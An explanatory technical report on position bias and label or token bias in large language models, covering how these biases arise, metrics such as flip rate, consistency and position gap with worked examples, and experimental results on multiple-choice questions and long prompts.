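# Position bias and token bias in large language models, and fine-tuning as a remedy

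## What position bias and token bias are

Large language models often choose between items, such as the options in an exam question, two competing answers, or twenty documents of which one holds a fact. The choice should depend on the content of the items. Position bias is a systematic change in a model's output caused by where an item appears in the prompt (the text the model receives) when its content stays the same. Token bias is a systematic preference triggered by particular letters, words or names that carry no relevant information. When the favoured token is an option label such as "A" or "1", researchers call this label bias.

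An ordinary multiple-choice question mixes position and label, because the first option is nearly always labelled "A". Asking a model three versions of the same question separates their effects. An example is "Which city is the capital of Australia?", with Canberra and Sydney as the two options.

| Version | First line | Second line | Model that goes by content | Model that always takes the first line | Model that always takes "A" |
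|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. Canberra | B. Sydney | A (Canberra) | A (Canberra) | A (Canberra) |
| Order swapped | B. Sydney | A. Canberra | A (Canberra) | B (Sydney) | A (Canberra) |
| Labels swapped | B. Canberra | A. Sydney | B (Canberra) | B (Canberra) | A (Sydney) |

All three models give the correct reply to the original, so that reply alone reveals nothing about how a model arrived at it. In the second version each letter travels with its city, and only the model with a position bias changes its mind about the capital. In the third the cities stay where they are and the letters trade places, which catches the model with a label bias. The replies A, B, B therefore point to a preference for the first place, and A, A, A to a preference for the letter. (A model that favours the last line would reply B, A, A.)

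*Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses these same two swaps and adds a third, in which the letters stay in place and only the texts switch, giving "A. Sydney" above "B. Canberra". This swap, which is an ordinary reshuffle of the options, cannot separate the two biases, because a model that replies "A" may be following either the letter or the position. *A Survey on Selection Bias in Large Language Models* (He, Zheng and Han, 2026) illustrates position bias with this same reshuffle, so the reply in its figure would fit label bias equally well.

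A bias is a tendency across many questions, so the answer to one question is weak evidence of it. The model may not know the capital and may be guessing.

### From a prompt to an option letter

A program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, each with its own number. The model then computes how likely each token in its vocabulary, the full list of tokens it can handle, is to come next. To produce a reply, software selects one token, often the most probable, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes this loop and how testers get an answer from it.

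The most common way for multiple-choice questions skips the writing altogether. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the tester compares the probabilities of the option letters as the next token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) gives the rule as

t̂ = argmax P(t | S), with t ranging over A, B, C and so on,

where S is the prompt and t̂ the letter that counts as the model's choice. The rule is convenient because a letter is normally a single token. In the main tokenizers that *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) covers, every label from A to J is exactly one. Even so, a letter can have more than one token: in Meta's Llama 3.1, "D" has the number 35, and "D" with a space before it has the number 423.

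A tester can also let the model write freely and search its text for a letter, which may give a different result from comparing the letters' probabilities. In an example from Hugging Face, the model earned a point because the correct letter was the most probable of the four, but the most probable next token overall was "Zygote". Some testers leave the letters out and compare the probabilities of the full answer texts. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, divide a multiple-choice test into the worked examples in the prompt, the labels, the order of the options and the rule for extracting the answer, and treat each as a possible source of bias.

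Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, model a preference for a letter as a prior, a share of probability that the letter receives regardless of the text it labels. They assume that the probability of a letter is proportional to this prior multiplied by the model's belief in the text.

Suppose a model has a prior of 0.7 for "A" and 0.3 for "B", and from the content alone would give Canberra 0.6 and Sydney 0.4. With Canberra as A, Canberra scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and Sydney scores 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the model picks Canberra. With the labels swapped, Canberra scores 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and Sydney scores 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the model picks Sydney. If the content alone had given Canberra 0.9, the swapped scores would have been 0.27 for Canberra and 0.07 for Sydney, and the model would still have picked Canberra. On this account,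 the prior changes the answer only when the content leaves enough doubt. The same researchers point out that in an ordinary prompt the prior also includes any preference for a position, because each letter always appears in the same position.

### Attention, the causal mask and positional encoding

Most current language models are transformers, networks that represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and revise these vectors layer by layer. Attention is the step in which tokens influence one another. For every token the network computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of token i with the key of token j to obtain a score, converts all the scores for token i into positive weights that sum to one (an operation called softmax), and adds up the values in proportion to the weights. In the notation of He and colleagues:

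Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, d is the length of a key vector, and M is the mask that determines which tokens can influence which. Models that generate text from left to right use a causal mask. Its entry for tokens i and j is 0 if j is the same token as i or comes before it. If j comes after i, the entry is minus infinity, which makes the attention weight of token i on token j zero.

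In the original version of the Australian question, the causal mask lets the vectors for "Sydney" take in information from "Canberra", but not the reverse. Reversing the list reverses this dependence. Only the tokens after the list, where the answer forms, can draw on both options. The network therefore performs a different computation for each order, and nothing in the mask makes the results agree. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also traces a bias towards early tokens to the causal mask.

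Positional encoding is the other way that order enters the model. The scores described so far depend on the vectors of the two tokens, not on the distance between them. Older transformers add a vector representing each token's position to that token's vector. Many recent models use rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. Because a score compares two rotated vectors, it depends on their positions only through the difference i − j. A simpler method, the decay mask, subtracts m(i − j) from the score, so that tokens further back count for less.

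A language model needs information about word order, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but mean different things. A list of answer options is unusual because its order should make no difference.

### Fine-tuning

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into probabilities. Pretraining adjusts them to predict the next token in very large collections of text. Supervised fine-tuning further trains the pretrained model on examples of prompts with desired outputs, so that the desired tokens become more probable after each prompt. In distillation, the desired outputs come from another model, or from the same model run under better conditions.

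Supervised fine-tuning can create these biases as well as reduce them. He et al. warn that if most of the correct answers in the training examples carry the label "A" or appear in the same position, the model tends to use that label or position as a shortcut. The obvious countermeasure is to train on each question with its answer options in several orders.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers instead of copying examples. A rule or a second model assigns each answer a reward, and training raises the probability of answers with higher rewards. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. For example, if a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one earns −1,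 and one answer in four is correct, the average is −0.5. The correct answer is 1.5 above the average and becomes more probable, while the wrong answers are 0.5 below it and become less probable. Standard GRPO treats two orderings of the same question as unrelated prompts.

Both kinds of training can require a lot of computing resources for a model with billions of weights, so many studies use low-rank adapters (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For example, a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds to W the product of two thin matrices, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. This product has the same dimensions as W, but it can vary in only eight independent directions, which is why it is called "low-rank".

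### How researchers use the terms

He et al. define selection bias as a systematic change in a model's decisions when the presentation of a task changes but its meaning does not. This is unrelated to the statistical term for skewed samples. In tasks where a model picks from a list, selection bias includes position bias and label bias. Position bias also occurs in long prompts, when a model makes more use of evidence in some places than in others.

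*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally defines what it means for a model to have no position bias. A prompt consists of a question and K segments, which may be answer options or documents. A model without position bias should perform about equally well, averaged over a dataset, under any two orderings (permutations) of these segments. A model can meet this condition even if reordering changes individual answers, because the average stays the same when one right answer turns wrong and one wrong answer turns right. The definition in He and colleagues is stricter in this respect because it concerns the decisions themselves.

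Researchers use these terms differently, so the swap they made in an experiment is a safer guide to what it tested than the term in the paper's title. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues use "selection bias" only for a preference for particular option letters. Ok, Park and Lee (2026) do the same in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, where they call a change of answer when the options are reordered "order sensitivity" and use "option bias" for the two together. Li and colleagues, however, count a preference for the label "(B)" as a form of position bias.

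"Token bias" has two established meanings. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues use the term for the prior on option letters described above. *A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a reliance on surface words in a reasoning problem. Under this second definition, a model has a token bias if systematically changing a problem's words, while keeping its logic intact, shifts the model's output in a predictable direction.

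One of Jiang and colleagues' test cases is the Linda problem from psychology, which describes a politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely than the first, whoever the person is. They put a worked example of this problem into the prompt and replace Linda with a man called Bob. In another test, they replace the horses with bunnies in a well-known puzzle about finding the fastest of twenty-five horses. In both tests, the bias can appear even if the model doesn't favour a particular letter or position.

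The survey by He and colleagues reconciles the two meanings by treating label bias as one form of a broader token bias, and this report uses the terms the same way. A preference for the letter "A" is therefore both label bias and token bias, while a response to the name "Linda" is only token bias. Neither is position bias, even when an experiment cannot distinguish it from position bias.

### Why the biases matter

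These biases most directly affect multiple-choice benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers compare models. A model might know the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and answer "A" to the rest. It would score about 70 if the correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters, 100 if they were all "A", and 60 if they were all "D". Reshuffling the options could therefore change the ranking of two equally knowledgeable models that are biased toward different letters. Li and colleagues see position bias as a threat to the validity of such benchmarks in general, since a high score may partly reflect a preference for a position.

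The damage can spread further when a model acts as a judge, scoring answers or deciding which of two is better, because developers use its verdicts to compare systems and to select training data for other models. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues warn that a biased judge's errors may grow in these later uses. If the developer randomizes the order of the answers, a preference for the first one mostly adds noise to the training data, but if one system's answers always come first, the preference consistently favors that system and the next model learns from the skewed data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines position bias in reward models, which supply the scores in many forms of reinforcement learning, so any preference they have directly affects training.

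Position bias can also arise in retrieval-augmented generation, where there are no option letters. A search component finds documents and places them in the prompt, and the model uses them to write an answer. The search component determines the order of the documents, which the user usually doesn't see. If the model uses the eleventh document less than the first, the user may get a wrong answer even though the correct information was in the prompt.

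## How the biases are measured

Researchers measure position bias and label bias by changing something that should not matter, such as the order of the options, and counting the changes in the output. Some of these measurements need no answer key. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that swapping two summaries cannot change which is better, so a judge whose verdict changes with the swap is wrong at least once.

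A list of K options has K! possible orders, which is 2 for two options, 24 for four and more than 3.6 million for ten. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues test all 24 orders of each four-option question. Ok and colleagues mostly use the K rotations (for four options, ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA), which are enough to show every option once in every position.

One test question asks which type of energy a radiator gives off and offers heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered "A" in all four rotations of the options, so it was right only when "heat" came first. In the other three rotations, the letter for "heat" still received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability that the model divided among the four letters. A test that used only the original order would have recorded a correct answer.

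### Accuracy as the correct answer moves

Suppose a tester places the correct option of every question at position j and measures the accuracy, A_j. Repeating this for each position gives the position gap:

position gap = max A_j − min A_j

He and colleagues apply the same subtraction to any score, such as a win rate, and to any change that preserves the meaning of the task. They call the result the sensitivity gap.

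Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, use the mean shift instead. This is the average distance between the accuracies A_j and the accuracy A_0 on the test in its original order:

mean shift = (1/K) Σ |A_j − A_0|

RStd, the standard deviation of recalls, works label by label. The recall r_l is the share of questions with correct label l that the model answers correctly, and r̄ is the mean recall over the K labels:

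RStd = √( (1/K) Σ (r_l − r̄)² )

If every question appears once with its correct option at each label, r_l equals A_l, and RStd is the standard deviation of the accuracies used to compute the position gap. The table shows the results of applying all three formulas to accuracies that Xue and colleagues measured on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after fine-tuning two Llama 2 models on it. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

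| Model | Original order | Correct answer at A | At B | At C | At D | Position gap | Mean shift | RStd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.6 | 65.7 | 45.6 | 58.4 | 47.8 | 20.1 | 7.7 | 8.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.2 | 54.8 | 64.6 | 56.3 | 61.5 | 9.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

None of the last three columns shows that the smaller model does best when the answer is A and the larger model does best when it is B. Like any ordinary reshuffle, this test also does not separate the effect of position from the effect of label.

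The mean shift also depends on where the original test puts its correct answers. If they had all been at A, the smaller model's starting accuracy would have been 65.7 and its mean shift 11.3, with no change to the model. Computing RStd from a single order assumes that the correct answers fall on the labels at random. Each label's recall then comes from a different set of questions, so harder questions under "D" would lower the recall for "D" even without any bias.

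With long prompts, researchers often want to know whether a model neglects the middle. The position gap cannot tell them, since accuracies of 80%, 60% and 80% at the beginning, middle and end give the same 20 points as a steady decline of 80%, 70% and 60%. He and colleagues therefore give a formula for T positions that compares the two ends with the worst position in between:

edge-to-middle gap = (A_1 + A_T)/2 − min A_t, with t ranging over the middle positions

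It comes to 20 points for the first set of accuracies and zero for the steady decline.

### Whether the choice itself changes

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice depends on the order:

flip rate = (questions whose chosen content differs between at least two orders) / (all questions)

Testers swap the order of the options and compare the content of the model's choices rather than their letters. A model that always replies "A" gives the same letter but picks a different option after each swap, so its flip rate is 100%.

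A question counts as flipped if even one reply among 24 differs, so adding orders can raise the flip rate but never lower it. A rate from two orders is therefore not comparable with one from 24. Every flipped question has at least one wrong answer, so over K rotations the flip rate cannot exceed K × (1 − accuracy). With four options (K = 4) and 95% accuracy, at most 20% of questions can flip. Ok and colleagues found that flip rates closely tracked accuracy across models and benchmarks, falling as accuracy rose, even in four-option tests where this limit had no effect.

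Consistency is a gentler measure. For a multiple-choice question, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues count how many of the 24 orders lead to the model's most frequent choice, n_mode, and average the resulting share over N questions:

consistency = (1/N) Σ n_mode / 24

Xue and colleagues call the same quantity "proportion of plurality agreement". A model that switches once in 24 orders scores 96% on that question, although the question counts as a flip. The lowest possible score is 25%, because one of the four options must receive at least a quarter of the choices. A model that always replies "A" gets this score, while one that guesses at random scores a little over a third, since chance usually gives one option more than a quarter of the choices.

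When a model compares pairs of answers, consistency is the share of pairs for which it picks the same answer in both orders. If every reply names a winner, consistency equals 1 minus the flip rate.

Consistent accuracy combines stability with correctness, but Zheng, Yuan and colleagues define it differently for the two tasks. In the judging task, a pair counts only if the model is right in both orders, so consistent accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. A multiple-choice question counts if the model's most frequent choice across the 24 orders is correct. A model that is right in 13 of the 24 orders gets full credit for the question, so consistent accuracy can be higher than ordinary accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

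### A worked example with 100 pairs

Suppose a model judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders. One answer in each pair is correct, and the judge must name a winner every time.

| Outcome over the two orders | Pairs | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer both times | 48 | 96 |
| Wrong answer both times | 12 | 0 |
| First slot both times | 30 | 30 |
| Second slot both times | 10 | 10 |
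| Total | 100 | 136 |

On the 40 pairs where the judge picks the same slot in both orders, its preferred answer changes, so the flip rate is 40% and consistency is 60%. Zarei and colleagues split the flip rate into primacy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot twice (30% here), and recency, the share on which it picks the second slot twice (10%). Consistent accuracy is 48%, and ordinary accuracy is 68%, or 136 correct verdicts out of 200.

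When the correct answer comes first, the judge is right on 48 + 30 = 78 pairs. When it comes second, the judge is right on 48 + 10 = 58. The position gap is primacy minus recency, or 30 − 10 = 20 points. If the 40 flips had split evenly between the two, the position gap would have been zero, but the flip rate would still have been 40%.

The four outcomes also lead to a simple identity. A pair that the judge gets right twice adds its full weight to accuracy, a pair that it gets wrong twice adds nothing, and a flipped pair adds half, because sticking to a slot is right in one order and wrong in the other. Therefore

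accuracy = consistent accuracy + (1 − consistency)/2

which gives 0.48 + 0.40/2 = 0.68 for this judge. The identity holds for any two-option task with one correct answer and valid replies throughout, and it makes it possible to check a published set of results or to fill in a missing number.

It also shows that a judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Suppose training removes all 40 flips:

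| Judge | Right twice | Wrong twice | Flipped | Consistency | Consistent accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48 | 12 | 40 | 60% | 48% | 68% |
| 20 flips become right, 20 wrong | 68 | 32 | 0 | 100% | 68% | 68% |
| 10 flips become right, 30 wrong | 58 | 42 | 0 | 100% | 58% | 58% |

In the last row, consistent accuracy rises by 10 points while ordinary accuracy falls by 10. A gain in consistent accuracy is therefore weak evidence of better judgment unless ordinary accuracy also rises.

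The identity does not hold for four options, since a model can flip between wrong answers, but its answers can still be stable without being correct. Ok and colleagues combined the probabilities from each order with those from its reverse, which removed about a third of the flips. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points.

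Ties complicate the count. If a judge may reply "Equal", two orders can also produce a tie both times or a winner once and a tie once. Zarei and colleagues treat a double tie as consistent and a single tie as a disagreement, and they report two rates:

strict reversal rate = (pairs with the same slot chosen twice) / (all pairs)

total disagreement = (pairs with the same slot chosen twice + pairs with exactly one tie) / (all pairs)

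The choice between measuring strict reversals and total disagreement can decide whether a remedy appears to work. When Zarei and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the "Equal" option in one set-up, strict reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but total disagreement rose from 27.1% to 39.2%. A judge that always replied "Equal" would score zero on both rates without ever picking a winner, so they also report winner coverage, the share of pairs on which the same summary wins in both orders.

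### Counting letters

Some measures look only at how often a model picks each letter. Most of them use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions p and q over the K letters:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k)

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In general, its value changes if p and q trade places.

Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, introduced Choice Kullback-Leibler Divergence (CKLD), which compares the letters a model picks with the letters that are correct. He and colleagues give a formula under nearly the same name that uses an even spread as the reference and works question by question:

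cKLD = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_k q_i(k) log( q_i(k) / (1/K) )

Here q_i(k) is the share of orders in which the model answers question i with letter k. The index k must stand for the letter, because if it stood for the text of the option, a perfectly consistent model would receive the worst possible value.

The two references can give different results. Suppose a model picks "A" for 40% of questions and each of the other three letters for 20%, and the correct answers have the same distribution. The divergence from the correct answers is zero, but the divergence from an even spread is 0.054 with natural logarithms, or 0.078 in base two. If the correct answers are evenly spread over the letters, the two references are the same.

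A value of zero does not mean that the model chose well, because it could pick each letter the right number of times on the wrong questions. Nor does it rule out flips. Ok and colleagues worked out the exact relation between letter counts and flips for tests that use all K rotations. A question on which the model sticks to one option adds one choice to every letter, so only flipped questions can make the totals uneven. It follows that

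standard deviation of the letter shares = flip rate × skew

where the skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among the flipped questions alone.

One model might flip on 40% of questions and give "A" 40% of its answers on them, with 20% for each of the other three letters. Another might flip on only 10% but give "A" 85% of its answers on those, with 5% for each other letter. If their answers on the remaining questions are evenly spread, both models pick "A" 31% of the time overall and each other letter 23%, so any statistic based on the overall counts is the same for both. If the first model's answers on flipped questions were also evenly spread, its letter counts would be balanced even though it still flipped on 40% of questions.

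The position gap likewise equals the flip rate multiplied by the gap among the flipped questions alone, so it can never exceed the flip rate. In the 100-pair example, the judge is right on 75% of the flipped pairs when the correct answer comes first and on 25% when it comes second. Multiplying this 50-point gap by the flip rate of 0.40 gives the 20 points found above. Ok and colleagues recommend reporting the flip rate, the skew and accuracy together.

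A tester who can see the model's probabilities can also look for a letter preference directly. He and colleagues describe a common practice of giving the model a neutral input with no real content and measuring how far its letter probabilities, p_0, depart from an even spread. One such measure is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |p_0(l) − 1/K|

This measure is 0.2 in the earlier Canberra example, where the prior is 0.7 for "A" and 0.3 for "B". Another measure is the variance of the correct option's probability across option orders, which can reveal an effect too small to change the answer.

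### Sampling noise

Each A_j is an estimate from a limited number of questions. For n independent questions and a true accuracy p, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 500 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points.

The position gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of these estimates, so it is normally above zero even if the true accuracies are all equal. With a separate set of 500 questions for each of four positions, the gap for an unbiased model would average about 4 points. With twenty positions it would average between 7 and 8, because extreme estimates are more likely when there are more of them. The mean shift and RStd are also positive by chance, because upward and downward errors don't cancel in either measure.

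Using the same questions at every position reduces the noise in the differences, because a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the difference between two positions. If 10% of 500 questions change between right and wrong, half in each direction, the standard error of the difference is √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points. With separate questions for each position, it would be 2.9 points.

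If a model's answers never depend on the order, its gap on reused questions is exactly zero. A model that is unbiased only in Li and colleagues' looser sense, meaning that its average accuracy is the same in every order, will usually still show a small gap. In the 100-pair example, the 20-point gap has a standard error of 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain that judge's preference for the first slot.

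### Repeated calls as a baseline

Software often draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a judge has no preference for either slot but picks the correct answer with a probability of only 90% on each call. Its verdicts on the two orders will disagree for 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs, the same rate as if it had judged one order twice. The flip rate is therefore 18% without any position bias. Primacy and recency would each be 9%, so the difference between them would be zero, correctly indicating no bias.

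A flip rate needs a baseline from identical calls. Ok and colleagues collected one for three OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions. They asked for a one-letter reply to each question in each of the four rotations of the answer options, then repeated the original order.

| Model | Answers that differ between two calls in the same order | Answers that differ between two calls in different orders | Flip rate over four rotations |
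|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

The flip rates in the last column compare four calls, which have more chances to disagree than two, so they are not clear evidence of order effects. Between two calls, reordering changed the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra about as often as repetition did. The difference was larger than sampling error would explain only for GPT-6 Luna. Ok and colleagues do not estimate how much of each flip rate comes from reordering. Subtracting one column from another would not give that estimate, because random changes can cancel an order effect as well as imitate one.

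Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to zero does not always make a judge's verdicts repeatable. Zarei and colleagues did so where they could and sent the same prompts to four judges three times. Among verdicts that named a winner in both of the runs compared, 1.6% to 4.3% changed for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and 11.2% to 14.9% changed for GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b. GPT-5-mini offers no temperature setting, and GPT-OSS-120b picks tokens at random while it reasons. The share of strict reversals was steadier, varying by at most 5.7 points between runs. A flip rate can therefore be reproducible even though some of the flips are due to chance.

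Small changes to a prompt's wording can change verdicts more than repeating the same prompt does. When Zarei and colleagues added the "Equal" option, judges switched from one summary to the other in 10.2% to 24.4% of the cases where they named a winner under both prompts. The researchers therefore do not interpret differences in strict reversals that are smaller than the switch rate for the same judge and layout.

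## Experiments that move the correct answer

Two papers from 2023 introduced the designs that most later experiments reuse. One reordered the answer options in exam questions, and the other moved a document to different positions in a long prompt. Developers have since replaced the models that both papers tested.

### Results on the models of 2023

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions. They used the correct answers to find the order of options that helped the model most and the one that hurt it most on each question. The ranges below run from the model's accuracy with every question in its worst order to its accuracy with every question in its best.

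| Questions | Options | GPT-4, original order | GPT-4, worst to best | InstructGPT, original order | InstructGPT, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 3 | 92.3% | 84.2–97.3% | 64.0% | 24.6–98.7% |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 5 | 84.3% | 71.7–94.6% | 72.3% | 48.3–91.4% |
| High school chemistry | 4 | 71.9% | 48.3–90.1% | 44.8% | 16.3–82.8% |
| Professional law | 4 | 66.1% | 53.4–78.2% | 48.6% | 23.7–74.3% |
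| Abstract algebra | 4 | 57.0% | 27.0–80.0% | 33.0% | 2.0–72.0% |

These ranges, which span 13 to 74 points, count every question on which some order turns a right answer into a wrong one, whichever position the model chooses instead. They therefore don't measure the position gap. A model that guessed at random would almost always get a four-option question right in at least one of its 24 orders and wrong in at least one other. Its range would run from about 0% to 100%, although its position gap would be close to zero. InstructGPT did little better than guessing on abstract algebra, so its wide range there is weak evidence of a preference for any position.

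Five worked examples in the prompt did not help much. GPT-4's accuracy still ranged from 34% to 78% on abstract algebra and from 48% to 92% on chemistry, depending on the order of the options. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that order matters mainly when a model is uncertain between two or three options and a preference for certain positions decides between them. The ranges were indeed wider where the models made more errors, and more than 60% of the questions on which order changed GPT-4's answer also had this problem with InstructGPT. When asked whether more than one option could well be the answer, the models answered "yes" for over 94% of the questions on which order changed their answer. The paper gives no matching figure for the other questions, so this result is hard to interpret.

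In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave language models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer. The others were distractors, the passages without the answer that a search system ranked as most relevant. The table shows accuracy with 20 passages as the passage containing the answer moved from first to last.

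| Model | No passages | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 22.0 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 16.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 4.5 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 4.2 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with the answer in the tenth passage than with no passages at all. Its accuracy forms a U when plotted against the answer's position, and this curve became the best-known result in the field. The U was less pronounced for the other models. MPT-30B-Instruct and Claude-1.3 had shallow curves, and LongChat-13B's accuracy barely recovered when the answer was at the end.

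Liu and colleagues found that neither difficult distractors nor a tendency to favor top search results alone explained the position effect. Using random Wikipedia passages as distractors made the task easier, but the models still used information in some positions much better than in others. The U-shaped accuracy curve also remained when the researchers shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random.

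The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was more accurate only when the answer was near the end of the prompt, while the 13B and 70B versions were more accurate when it was near either end. Further training for chat reduced the 13B version's accuracy gap between positions from 20 points to 10 but made little difference to the 70B version.

### Multiple choice on newer models

Li and colleagues repeated both designs on eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The smallest was Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion weights, and the largest of known size was DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion. For multiple choice, they ran the roughly 14,000 questions of MMLU four times, placing the correct option first on every question in the first run, then second, third and fourth in the later runs. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the correct option was always "A" in the first run and always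 "D" in the last.

They ran every model with four prompts. In two, they asked for the answer directly, once with five worked examples and once without. In the other two, they asked the model to reason step by step first. The table gives the position gaps in points, with all models in non-thinking mode.

| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples |
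|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Qwen3-1.7B had the largest gap. With five examples in the prompt, its accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct option moved from "A" to "B". Its gap was 15.3 points without the examples. Li and colleagues note that the correct answers in such examples may be unevenly spread across the letters, so part of the bias can come from the prompt. The examples also widened the gaps of Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.2, but they slightly narrowed the gaps of four other models and reduced Qwen3-32B's gap by more than half.

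Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. The smallest model clearly fits this pattern, with an average gap of 20.7 points over the four prompts, but the larger models fit it less consistently. Qwen3-235B averages 6.6 points, more than Qwen3-8B with 5.4.

The number of weights in use may be a better guide than the total. Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-235B and the DeepSeek models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Qwen3-30B uses about 3 billion and averages 8.2 points, which places it between the 1.7B and 8B models. From about 22 billion active weights upwards, the averages lie between 3.8 and 6.6 points with no further trend. (OpenAI does not publish the size of GPT-5.2.)

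Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap more consistently, in 13 of the 16 comparisons. With five examples, it cut the gap from 56.9 to 5.5 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 19.8 to 1.0 for Qwen3-30B. The main exception was GPT-5.2, whose gap rose from 2.2 to 8.1 points.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite effect in four small models that chose between economic options. It fits a statistical model to their choices, in which the coefficient α measures position bias and zero means none. Step-by-step reasoning raised α from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3 8B, α changed from 0.31 to −1.14, a stronger bias toward the opposite position. Reasoning also generally made the choices more deterministic, which may explain part of the increase in bias.

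The two results are compatible if reasoning reduces position bias by finding the correct answer. A model that works out the answer to an exam question no longer has to choose by position. But a choice that depends on someone's attitude to risk has no correct answer, and the model's written reasoning can build on whichever option it considered first.

Reward models show the same bias under this design. *One Bias After Another* moved the correct answer from A to D and found statistically significant differences across positions, ranging from 2% to 28%, in every reward model tested.

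### Other languages

Li and colleagues also used translations of MMLU into Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, with 1,425 questions per language. The position gaps below are for step-by-step reasoning with no examples in the prompt.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
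| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
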